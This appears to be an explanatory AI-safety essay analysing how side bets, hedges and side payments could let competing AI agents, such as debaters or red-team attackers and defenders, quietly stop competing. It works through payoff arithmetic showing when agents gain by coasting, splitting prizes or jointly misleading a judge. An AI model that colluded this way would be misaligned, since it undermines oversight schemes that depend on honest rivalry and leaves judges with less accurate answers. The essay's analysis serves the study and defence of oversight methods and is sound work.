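# Side bets and hedging as hidden channels for coordination between AI agents

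## What is a side bet between AI agents, and why does it matter?

A side bet between AI agents is a deal in which agents that compete at a task agree to transfer reward to one another depending on who wins. For example, two AI systems might debate a question in front of a human judge, with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Each has good reason to look for mistakes in the other's case, so the judge hears about mistakes that an unaided person would have missed. But if the two agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser half the reward, each ends up with 1/2 whatever the verdict, and neither gains by exposing the other's errors. The judge cannot see that this has happened, because a transcript from debaters who found no errors looks much like one from debaters who did not look for any.

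The case is hypothetical, though agents can now pay each other. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). A payment can be money or anything else that both agents value and one can pass to the other.

### Games, payoffs and bets

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players choose actions that together determine what each player receives, called its payoff. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the others lose, so the total payoff is fixed. The debate above is zero-sum because the two payoffs always add up to 1. Some authors reserve the term for totals of exactly 0, but subtracting 1/2 from each payoff gives that total without changing any player's incentives. The principal is the person or organisation that sets up the contest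 and wants something from it, here a true answer. The principal's gain or loss is not counted in the total, so the outcome of a zero-sum game can still matter a good deal to the principal.

A side payment is a transfer between players that the rules of their game do not provide for. If its size or direction depends on who wins, or on another outcome of the game, it is a side bet. A hedge is a position that pays an agent when the agent loses, so that its total payoff depends less on the result. The debaters' deal is a side bet that hedges both of them, but an agent could also hedge without its opponent's knowledge, by betting against itself with an outsider. Two opponents could also make a side bet that widens the gap between their payoffs: if the loser must pay the winner an extra 1, the winner ends with 2 instead of 1, and the loser with −1 instead of 0.

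Each debater's incentive to win depends on the prize spread, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. If the winner gives the loser a share *s* of a prize of 1, the spread is (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*. When *s* is 1/4, winning is worth 1/2 more than losing. When *s* is 1/2, winning and losing are worth the same, and above 1/2 each debater would rather lose.

Research on AI agents has no settled definition of a side bet, and the closest concept comes from economics. *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes a model by the economists Jackson and Wilkie in which every player, before the game begins, commits to side payments that depend on the outcome. These commitments determine in advance which outcomes the players will prefer. *Endogenous games with goals* (2013) points out, for artificial agents, that such payments move payoff between players without creating or destroying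 any. A tax, by contrast, takes payoff away from the players. The debate with its side bet is therefore still a zero-sum game, since the payoffs of 1/2 and 1/2 add up to 1 as before. But the debaters no longer have a reason to compete, and a principal who checks only that the rewards sum to a constant will not detect this.

All this arithmetic assumes transferable utility, meaning that players can transfer payoff to one another one for one, as with money they value linearly. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explicitly assumes that outcomes are in dollars and that the players value dollars the same way. That is a fair approximation for two firms, but it needs to be justified for two trained models.

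### Contests that serve a third party

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the debate game as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge picks a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of being picked. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, one can hope that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy).

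One of their examples shows how much debate depends on the opponent. The debaters are asked how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to test. A lying Alice loses if Bob picks a half with a wrong count every time, but if he gets half the prize regardless, he has no reason to do so. Once both debaters receive 1/2 whatever happens, every pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, including pairs in which both lie, so there is no longer any basis for the hope about truthful equilibria.

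In a red-team game, an attacker tries to make a model misbehave and a defender tries to resist, and the principal wants to learn what flaws this exposes. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model for both roles. The attacker rewrites a seed request, the defender answers, and an automatic classifier decides whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. A harmful answer lowers the defender's reward by exactly as much as it raises the attacker's. Some seed requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues prove that if a plain refusal scores zero, then at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, as measured by the reward model. The proof covers only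 the pure zero-sum game. The training game also rewards both sides for correct formatting, and the attacker for keeping to the intent of the seed request, so their rewards do not always sum to zero.

OpenAI has since built such a game on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains one attacker against a population of defenders. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password-like key, and a place to plant its text, typically the output of a tool that the defender uses. It tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. If the attack breaks the rules, it gets zero reward. Otherwise, the system plants it and lets the defender continue its task. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the task. These rewards are "typically asymmetric" and need not add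 up to a constant. For example, if the attack fails and the defender also fails its task, both may receive no reward. Some outcomes are then better for both players than others, which gives them a shared interest even before either offers a payment. Neither training scheme includes a way for attacker and defender to pay each other, so neither is evidence about side bets.

Auctions are a commercial version of these games. A seller who does not know how much buyers will pay for an item lets the price rise until only one bidder remains. If one bidder would pay up to 100 and the other up to 80, the price stops near 80, but if the second bidder stays away, the seller gets only the opening price. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that markets are efficient because of competition, and that several methods for making AI safe, such as adversarial training,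 also depend on agents not cooperating.

### Betting, paying for an action, and coordinating without payment

If the stronger bidder gives the weaker one 20 to stay away, that is a side payment rather than a side bet, because it buys a particular action. A side bet leaves each agent free to act as it likes but changes how much it wants to win. To pay for an action, the buyer has to be able to tell whether the seller performed it, and nobody can easily tell whether a debater searched hard for errors and found none. A bet on the debate's outcome avoids this problem because the agents can settle it by looking only at the verdict.

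A side contract is an agreement between agents, outside the principal's contract, that can cover both actions and payments. In the model in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, each player proposes what both should do and how much money should change hands. If the proposals match, the deal goes through as though a trusted third party had carried it out. If they don't, each player takes a fallback action it named beforehand.

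Agents can also coordinate without paying each other. The best-known case is pricing programs that learn by trial and error. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) recounts how such programs, competing in a simulated market, learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish rivals that cut them, although nobody had programmed the scheme or given them a way to communicate. Two debaters could in principle learn to spare each other's errors the same way. But a scheme of reward and punishment requires repeated interaction, whereas an enforceable side bet can work in a single contest between strangers. Findings about one therefore may not apply to the other, and most experiments on collusion between AI agents involve no payment.

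### When cooperation counts as collusion

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a definition in terms of payoffs alone. Write π for the policies that all the players follow at present, π′ for some other set of policies, and *U* for a player's expected payoff. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π, for a group of at least two colluders and a separate group of at least one victim, if

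*U*(π′) > *U*(π) for every colluder, and *U*(π′) < *U*(π) for every victim.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, apply the weak form to language models, which need not play equilibria. They gave two players in a four-player bluffing game a secret message channel. The allies largely stopped challenging each other's bluffs, and their rewards rose. In one comparison, the allies' rewards rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the average for the other two players fell from 3.89 to 3.06. Both inequalities hold, so this is weak collusion without payment.

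The two debaters fit the definition less easily. If they are equally good, each expects 1/2 with or without the bet, so the bet alone raises nobody's payoff. The definition applies only if the bet also saves them something, such as the effort of arguing, and only if the judge counts as a player with a payoff to lose. The strong form is also hard to apply, because slack debating is not an equilibrium of the original game, where either debater could win by attacking. It becomes an equilibrium only when the side payment is part of the game.

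Foxabbott and colleagues left secrecy and intention, which people usually associate with collusion, out of their definition, arguing that the harm is the same without them and that artificial systems may have no intentions. Others keep one or the other. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires that agents "secretly coordinate" against the rules that the designer intended. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) requires a coordinated deviation from rules or norms, for advantage at the expense of others. In competition law, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), collusion requires an agreement, and tacit coordination is generally lawful. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) adds that an intent to reach prices above the competitive level is often enough to establish illegal collusion. A test that requires an agreement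 misses pricing programs that never communicate, but it would cover a side bet, which is by nature an agreement, if anyone could prove that the bet existed.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that a definition based on payoffs still depends on intention, because it presupposes that agents have known and coherent goals. They would have an outside party say which actions are harmful. They also require communication, direct or through intermediaries, and count watching another agent's past actions as communication. Ideally, the messages would have to cause the harm, but testing that requires rerunning events without the messages, so in practice they accept correlation. The objection to payoffs is strongest where agents have no score. In a bluffing game or a red-team game, someone assigns points, which can be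 counted without assuming anything about what a model wants.

Whether collusion requires intent matters particularly for hedging. In the earlier example, the debater who bets against itself with an outsider argues less hard and collects on its hedge, its unsuspecting opponent wins more often, and the judge learns less. If collusion is defined by payoffs alone, the opponent is a colluder. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that collusion requires both players to be complicit, and on that view there is no collusion, only one agent with a bad incentive. That seems the better description, though the judge still learns less.

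A payment between players can also be welcome. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is worth 0 to each, and a lone defector gets 1 and leaves the other with −2. Suppose each player commits to pay the other 2 whenever it defects. A lone defector now ends with 1 − 2 = −1, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If the players are two firms deciding whether to pollute a river, the contract should benefit everyone. If they are two bidders and "cooperate" means "bid low", the same contract harms the seller, but the payoff table is identical because it includes only the players.

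This is why Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation, and why collusion here means coordination that benefits some agents and harms a principal or another party. The harm can still be measured. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds up a third party's welfare over time, giving later periods less weight, and counts the outcome as collusion when the players do better, and the third party worse, than under the Nash equilibrium of a single round. For a debate, one would compare the judge's accuracy with and without the side bet. The difference depends on how much honest rivalry between the debaters helps the judge. If lies turn out to be easy to defend, it helps little, so the bet lowers the judge's accuracy only slightly.

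## Why would two opponents bet against themselves?

An even split of the prize does not raise the expected payoff of two equally good debaters. If one of them wins 70% of the time, the split lowers that debater's expected payoff by 0.2 of the prize and raises the other's by the same amount, so the stronger debater will refuse. In every zero-sum game with transferable utility, a side payment can help one player only as much as it hurts the other. Opponents who bet against themselves must therefore be gaining something that the official rewards don't include.

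Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use a simple piece of algebra that shows where such a gain can come from. Write A for what the first player receives in a given outcome and B for what the second receives. Then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The shared part, (A + B)/2, is the same for both players. The rival part, (A − B)/2 for one and (B − A)/2 for the other, is a zero-sum game. A side payment moves money between the players without changing A + B, so it directly changes only the rival part. It can create a joint gain only by leading the players to an outcome where the shared part is larger.

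Their example has two hot-dog sellers who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers a day and a beach with 200. The first seller earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and if they choose the same place they divide its customers equally. Left to themselves, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second seller went to the airport instead, they would earn $600 and $80, and the shared part would rise from 200 to 340. The second seller will not move for nothing, but a payment of $160 from the first leaves them with $440 and $240, and both are better off. (This payment buys an action, so it is a side payment but not a side bet.)

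In a zero-sum game B = −A, so the shared part is zero in every outcome and the players together have nothing to gain by moving from one outcome to another. They have nothing to gain together in the debate either, because the shared part is 1/2 whoever wins. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) treats zero-sum games as the case with no possibility of cooperation. But the argument assumes that A and B include everything the players care about, and that $10 is worth ten times as much to them as $1. If either assumption fails, a game that looks zero-sum to the principal may have a shared part that the players can increase.

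### Effort that costs something

Arguing well may lower a debater's payoff, for example by using up limited tool calls or drawing a penalty that its trainers place on long answers. The prizes still add up to a constant, but the agents' net payoffs do not, because what one agent loses through effort does not go to the other. The shared part of their payoffs is then half the total prize minus half of what the two lose through effort, and they can raise it by trying less.

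*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) gives a model for calculating how much less. Lazear and Rosen wanted to explain why firms pay executives as if a promotion were a prize. In their model, two workers each choose a level of effort (in the original, an investment in skill) and produce output equal to that effort plus luck. The worker with the higher output gets the larger prize. Lazear and Rosen assume that the workers neither communicate nor collude, so their result describes a contest without a side bet.

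Suppose both agents put in the same effort *e*, so that luck alone decides the winner. If one of them now adds a little effort, it wins some contests that it would have lost narrowly. Its chance of winning rises by *g* for each unit added, where *g* is the density, at zero, of the difference between the two agents' luck. With a prize spread of *D*, a unit of extra effort is therefore worth *gD*. If effort costs *ke*²/2 in total, the next unit costs *ke*. Each agent adds effort until the gain equals the cost:

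*gD* = *ke*, so *e* = *gD*/*k*.

Lazear and Rosen derive the general version, in which the marginal cost of effort, whatever its form, equals the spread multiplied by *g*. The size of the prizes affects only whether anyone enters. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) has a similar result for contests with several ranked prizes, where effort depends on the gaps between consecutive prizes and not on the prizes' absolute values.

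If the winner pays the loser an amount *t*, the spread shrinks to *D* − 2*t*. Suppose the prize is 10 for the winner and nothing for the loser, with *g* = 0.2 and *k* = 1. Each agent wins half the time, so its expected prize is 5 whatever the bet, and its net payoff is 5 minus the cost of its effort.

| Winner pays loser | Prize spread | Effort of each | Cost of effort | Net payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
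| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 3.72 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a payment of 5, the agents stop trying and each gains 2 compared with an honest contest. Above 5, each would try to lose. But a payment of 2.5 already gives them three quarters of the possible gain, and raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.08 each. A principal who looks only for evenly split prizes would therefore miss bets that are nearly as good for the agents.

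The agents could also promise each other to be lazy, but without a bet they would be tempted to break the promise. If luck follows a bell curve and *g* is 0.2, an agent that secretly puts in an effort of 1.5 against an idle opponent wins about 77% of the time and nets about 6.6 instead of 5. The bet removes this temptation because winning no longer brings in anything extra, although the winner might still refuse to pay.

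The most that each agent can save is *g*²*D*²/2*k*, the whole cost of its effort in an honest contest. If a noisier judge halves *g* to 0.1, effort in the honest contest falls from 2 to 1, and the bet saves only 0.5 instead of 2. If the principal doubles the prize spread to 20, honest effort doubles but the saving rises to 8. So the settings that make agents work hardest, a discerning judge and a large prize, also give them the most to gain from a bet. (The formula does not cover a judge who hardly ever errs. Lazear and Rosen show that a stable pair of effort levels may not exist unless luck plays a significant part.)

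Lazear and Rosen considered prize sharing in a footnote and rejected it. They argue that workers would never agree to it, because effort would fall to zero and the firm would go bankrupt. Their argument holds because, in their model, competition forces the firm to pay out exactly what its workers produce, so workers who produce nothing have nothing to share. A debate judge, however, awards the prize whether or not the debaters worked for it, and may not be able to tell whether they did. In professional sport, the league itself sometimes shares revenue among the teams. Palomino and Rigotti (2000), in *The Sport League's Dilemma*, conclude from their model that this makes the teams more evenly matched but weakens their incentive to win.

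*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, to show how each model ranked them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece was selected as the best. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since work produced when the prompt urged them to perform well won 76.8% of comparisons.

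If a larger prize does not raise effort, a smaller one should not lower it, so a side bet described in the prompt would not save these models any effort. However, the experiment involved no bets or payments between agents, gave the prizes to third parties, and did not examine training. A training algorithm that rewards winning and penalises length should shorten the arguments of a debater that gets half the prize whether it wins or loses, even if the model does not respond to a prize described in its prompt. Saving effort is therefore a more plausible motive for side bets during training than for bets offered to a finished model in a conversation.

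### Aversion to risk

Even if effort is no burden, two opponents can gain from a bet if they dislike uncertainty. Suppose the winner gets 16 and the loser nothing, and each agent values an amount *x* at √*x*, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. An even chance of 16 or 0 is then worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2 to each agent. If they agree beforehand that the winner will pay the loser 8, each is sure to get 8, which is worth √8 ≈ 2.83. The total money is still 16, but its total value to the agents rises from 4 to about 5.66. A game can therefore be zero-sum in money but not in what the players care about. Kalai and Kalai limit their solution to risk-neutral players, who value a gamble at its average payout.

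A partial hedge again brings most of the benefit. If the winner pays only 4, each agent has an even chance of 12 or 4, worth about 2.73, and winning still pays 8 more than losing. Two agents who only wanted to reduce risk could settle for this partial hedge and still be keen to win.

A principal who knows that the contestants dislike risk may narrow the gap between the prizes. Lazear and Rosen calculated the best prizes for workers with square-root utility who differ only in their outside income. Workers with less outside income mind a loss more. When luck has a large effect on the outcome, the best contest leads workers with an outside income of 100 to put in an effort of 0.84, and those with an income of 25 to put in only 0.57, compared with 1 for a risk-neutral worker. These prizes already balance insurance against effort, so workers who add a side bet are better insured and put in less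 effort than the firm planned.

The organiser can also sell the hedge. In Sela and Minchuk's *Contests with Insurance*, contestants can pay a premium before the contest, and the organiser refunds the cost of their effort if they do not win. An organiser who values both the premiums and the contestants' efforts can profit from this. Unlike a side bet, this insurance has terms set by the organiser and pays nothing to a loser who made no effort.

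Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured how risk-averse AI models are by offering them a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or none and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They looked for the sure amount at which a model was indifferent between the two. An agent with square-root utility would be indifferent at 5 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as perfect risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose.

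*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the alternative's, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. The models also did not consistently weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, a common human trait that would give an agent another reason to hedge.

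Risk aversion therefore looks like a weak motive for most current models, though the newest Claude models are the main exception. But all these choices involved hypothetical tokens or money, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent. Neither experiment let a model insure itself with an opponent.

### Stakes outside the game

The official rewards may also leave out something that one or both agents want from the verdict. Suppose Alice and Bob debate for a prize of 10, Alice defends a false answer, and each of them gains an extra 3 if the judge accepts it. They might be two copies of a model with the same hidden preference. If Alice wins, she gets 13 and Bob gets 3. If Bob wins, he gets 10 and she gets nothing. Their combined gain is 16 if Alice wins and 10 if Bob wins, although the official rewards total 10 either way.

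Without a bet, Bob still argues for the truth, since he gets 10 if he wins and 3 if he loses. If the two agents agree that the winner will pay the loser 5, each ends with 8 when the judge accepts the false answer and 5 otherwise. Because the bet splits the total equally, they no longer compete, and Bob now wants to lose. In the earlier example the agents only stopped looking for errors, but here they both gain from misleading the judge.

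Only one agent needs an outside stake, because it can pay the other to help. In Kalai and Kalai's example, one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $101. The first player has no reason to do this without payment, but if the second pays $51, both end up $50 ahead.

In the debate, suppose that only Alice benefits from the false answer and that it is worth 6 to her. She could promise to pay Bob 6.5 if she wins, in exchange for his promise to pay her 5 if he wins. Alice then gets 9.5 for winning and 5 for losing, while Bob gets 5 for winning and 6.5 for losing, so both prefer that Alice win. If they are equally skilled, an honest contest would give Alice 8 and Bob 5 on average. If Bob helps Alice win, each gets 1.5 more than that.

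Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives some evidence that stakes outside a contest can affect how hard a model tries. When they told models that winning would fund something harmful, the models' work beat work done for no stated cause in only 40.5% of comparisons, even with outright refusals excluded. No opponent offered the models anything for doing badly, so the experiment did not test bets. The result is also hard to reconcile with their main finding, that the models' own rankings of outcomes made no difference to the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop may reflect that training more than a weighing of outcomes. An agent like Alice would need an outside preference that affects its work, which the measured rankings did not.

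### Betting on oneself

The bets so far have paid the loser. If the loser pays the winner instead, both agents work harder. In the contest for a prize of 10, an extra payment of 2.5 from loser to winner widens the spread from 10 to 15. Each agent's effort rises from 2 to 3, so the principal gets more work for the same prize money, while each agent's net payoff falls from 3 to 0.5.

Agents might accept such a bet if both overestimate their chances. An agent that expects to win 73% of the time thinks a bet of 2.5 on itself is worth 0.73 × 2.5 − 0.27 × 2.5 = 1.15. Its opponent, equally confident, expects the same gain, but their combined gain is always zero.

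Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found this kind of overconfidence. They staged 60 debates among ten language models and asked each debater, after every speech, for a private "bet" on its own victory from 0 to 100. The average bet rose from 72.9 at the start to 83.3 at the end, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides finished above 75. The bets only expressed confidence, since no money was at stake and the debaters could not make agreements with each other. The models date from early 2025, but later work has also found overconfidence on other tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one model predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where it succeeded 22% of the time.

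An overconfident model may well act on its overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Accepting a contract was in effect a bet on oneself, though with an employer rather than a rival. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. All the models overestimated their chances. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates, though many of the larger models became cautious after failing.

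Overconfidence does not always lead agents to bet on themselves, because they may also foresee the extra effort. Suppose each agent puts its own chance of winning at *p*, and both know how effort will respond to the spread. Each then thinks that a spread of *S* brings it (*p* − 1/2)*S* more than an even share of the prize, at a cost in effort of *g*²*S*²/2*k*. The difference is greatest when

*S* = (*p* − 1/2)*k*/*g*².

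With *g* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, the best spread is 25(*p* − 1/2). Agents that know they are evenly matched choose a spread of zero, which is a full hedge. Two overconfident agents with *p* = 0.73 hedge partially, reducing the spread from the original 10 to 5.75. They would bet on themselves only if *p* were above 0.9. But if a noisier judge lowers *g* to 0.1, effort matters less and the best spread becomes 100(*p* − 1/2). The same two agents would then choose a spread of 23, more than double the original.

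The calculation assumes that confidence does not change how much an agent thinks extra effort will help. Agents that ignore the cost of effort will want to bet on themselves whenever *p* is above 1/2. Prasad and Nguyen's results suggest how easily agents could move between the two cases. When they told models debating identical copies that the odds were 50%, the average opening estimate fell to 50.0, but it rose to 57.1 by the end. An even split, the hedge that best suits the agents, is therefore most likely to appeal to copies of one model that know they are copies. Developers often set up debate and self-play this way.

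### Bets on different information

Opponents can also disagree because they know different things. One debater may have found a weakness in the other's case, while the other has found a strong piece of evidence. Each then has a reason to think it will win, so a bet seems to suit both, but under standard economic theory rational players should not make such a bet.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved this as the no-trade theorem. Suppose that traders have already made every trade that could benefit them all, that none of them likes risk for its own sake, and that they agree on how to interpret new evidence. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a further trade, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, then nobody can strictly gain from that trade. This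 is because each side's willingness to trade is evidence that the other side should decline. Milgrom and Stokey mention in a footnote that a colleague named the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

They give an example, here with names added. Alice wins a dollar from Bob if the answer to some question is yes, and pays him a dollar if it is no. The answer is related to a signal from 1 to 5, with these joint probabilities:

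| Signal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Alice learns only which of three groups contains the signal: {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Bob's groups are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Suppose the signal is 3. Alice knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes yes twice as likely as no. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes no twice as likely as yes. If they consider nothing else, both accept the bet.

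But Bob would refuse if he saw a 1, since yes is then 80% likely. So if Alice knew that the signal was 1 or 2 and Bob accepted, she could conclude that it was 2, which favours Bob, and she would refuse. Bob can work this out, so if he knows that the signal is 2 or 3 and Alice accepts, he can conclude that it is 3, where yes and no are equally likely. Alice can rule out 4 by similar reasoning. The bet that looked good to both is therefore a coin toss, and if they dislike risk even slightly, both decline it.

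The theorem does not rule out the hedges described earlier. It assumes that the traders start with no gains left to share, but two debaters who find effort burdensome or face an uninsured risk still have gains to share. Milgrom and Stokey also note that side bets can become attractive to risk-averse traders when the market does not offer them the insurance they need. The theorem allows traders to disagree from the start, but assumes that they have already made whatever bets that disagreement justifies. Two debaters who are overconfident before the debate begins may therefore still bet.

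The theorem also doesn't apply when agents draw different conclusions from the same evidence. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) describes two traders with square-root utility who each own 5 units of a good in each of three possible states of the world. After a public announcement that they interpret differently, one gives up 0.19 units in two of the states for 0.30 in the third, and both think they are better off. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters seem to have done something similar, since both sides read largely the same transcript and both became more confident.

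People often bet when theory implies that they should not. *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, 2015) reports a high rate of betting in games where the players as a group are bound to lose money. A common explanation is that people do not think far enough about why others are willing to bet.

AI agents may have the same weakness. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders private signals about a yes-or-no question and let them trade on the answer. If they reasoned correctly about each other's trades, the price of the right answer would end up close to 1. In the median market, the price came close to 1 in the two easiest versions of the task but reached only 0.73 in a harder one. In the hardest, which required more than two levels of reasoning about what the others knew, it was 0.5, no better than a guess.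 Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in every version except the hardest, where they were less often confidently wrong and their prices more often stayed near 0.5.

These agents traded with an automated market, not an opponent in a contest, so the results are evidence about their reasoning but not about side bets. Still, the traders failed at reasoning about as deep as Bob's in Milgrom and Stokey's example, where he has to consider what Alice would infer if he accepted. An AI debater might therefore accept a bet on private information that a fully rational one would decline. If each side's information makes it expect to win, each will bet on itself, which widens the spread between its payoffs for winning and losing and makes both argue harder. A principal should worry instead about bets that pay the loser, which agents can want even when they have the same information.

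## Would the opponents agree on a side deal and keep it?

Two evenly matched debaters competing for a prize of 10 would each gain 2 if they split it and saved their effort, but they may not reach that deal. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) showed that people can fail to agree on whatever gives them the largest total, even when everyone knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing to write and every promise is binding. Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that people will reach such an agreement if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear.

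### Promises that undo each other

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, all the players first promise payments to one another, simultaneously and publicly. A promise can depend on everything the players go on to do, for example "I will pay you 2 if you contribute and I don't". The players then choose their actions, and the promised payments follow automatically. Jackson and Wilkie look for equilibria in which no player gains by changing either its promises or its later actions.

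In their main example, Alice and Bob (names added) each decide whether to spend 5 on something that benefits both. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth another 3. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| Who contributes | No promises | Each pays the other 2 for contributing | Alice changes her promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only Alice | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
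| Only Bob | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without promises this is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither player contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by not contributing, so both can contribute and each get 2.

But Alice can do better with a different promise. Suppose Bob still offers her 2 for contributing, while she offers him 1.1 for each contribution that either of them makes. She would now have to pay Bob for her own contribution, which makes contributing unattractive to her whatever he does, so her promise commits her to not contributing. Bob can see this, and he contributes alone because 0.1 is better than nothing. Alice ends with 2.9 instead of 2.

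Bob could use the same trick, so the original pair of promises is not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie show that no other pair would sustain mutual contribution either. They define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. For Alice this is 3, because she can pay Bob just over 1 to contribute and then receive the 4 without contributing herself. Bob's promises can't hold her below 3, since she can cancel any of them by promising to return the money in the same circumstances. A stable deal must therefore give each player at least 3, or 6 in total, but mutual contribution produces only 4. In the remaining equilibria, the players choose their promises at random and the result is inefficient, meaning that their total payoff is less than the largest possible.

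A small change in the payoffs makes the deal possible. Suppose mutual contribution gives each player 3, mutual refusal gives each 1, and a lone contributor gets 0 while the other gets 4. The solo payoffs are still 3 each, but mutual contribution now yields 6 in total, which covers them, so both players contribute. The games differ in how much the second contribution adds. As the number of contributors goes from zero to one to two, the total rises from 0 to 3 to 4 in the first game and from 2 to 4 to 6 in the second. In any symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the deal fails if the second contribution adds less than the first, because each player would then rather pay the other to be the only contributor.

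This matters for the debaters because each saves effort separately. Suppose they compete for a prize worth 10. Each can either work, at a cost of 2, or coast, and a debater that works against one that coasts wins 80% of the time. If both work, each nets 3. If both coast, each gets 5. If only Alice works, she nets 6 and Bob gets 2. The total is 6 when both work, 8 when one coasts and 10 when both do, so the second debater to coast adds as much as the first. Alice's solo payoff is 5, because she could pay Bob just over 1 to coast while she works. Bob's is the same, and the two add up to 10, exactly what coasting together provides. If each promises to pay the other 1 for any debate in which it works and the other coasts, the deal is stable. Jackson and Wilkie's obstacle is real, but it does not protect a judge in the simplest case.

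### Deals that take effect all at once or step by step

Jackson and Wilkie assume that a player must accept any payment it is offered. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, lets the recipient refuse, and finds that this does not by itself get both players to contribute in the first prisoner's dilemma. Alice can refuse all of Bob's offers and promise him 1.5 if he contributes and she does not. He then contributes alone for a net 0.5, and she gets 2.5.

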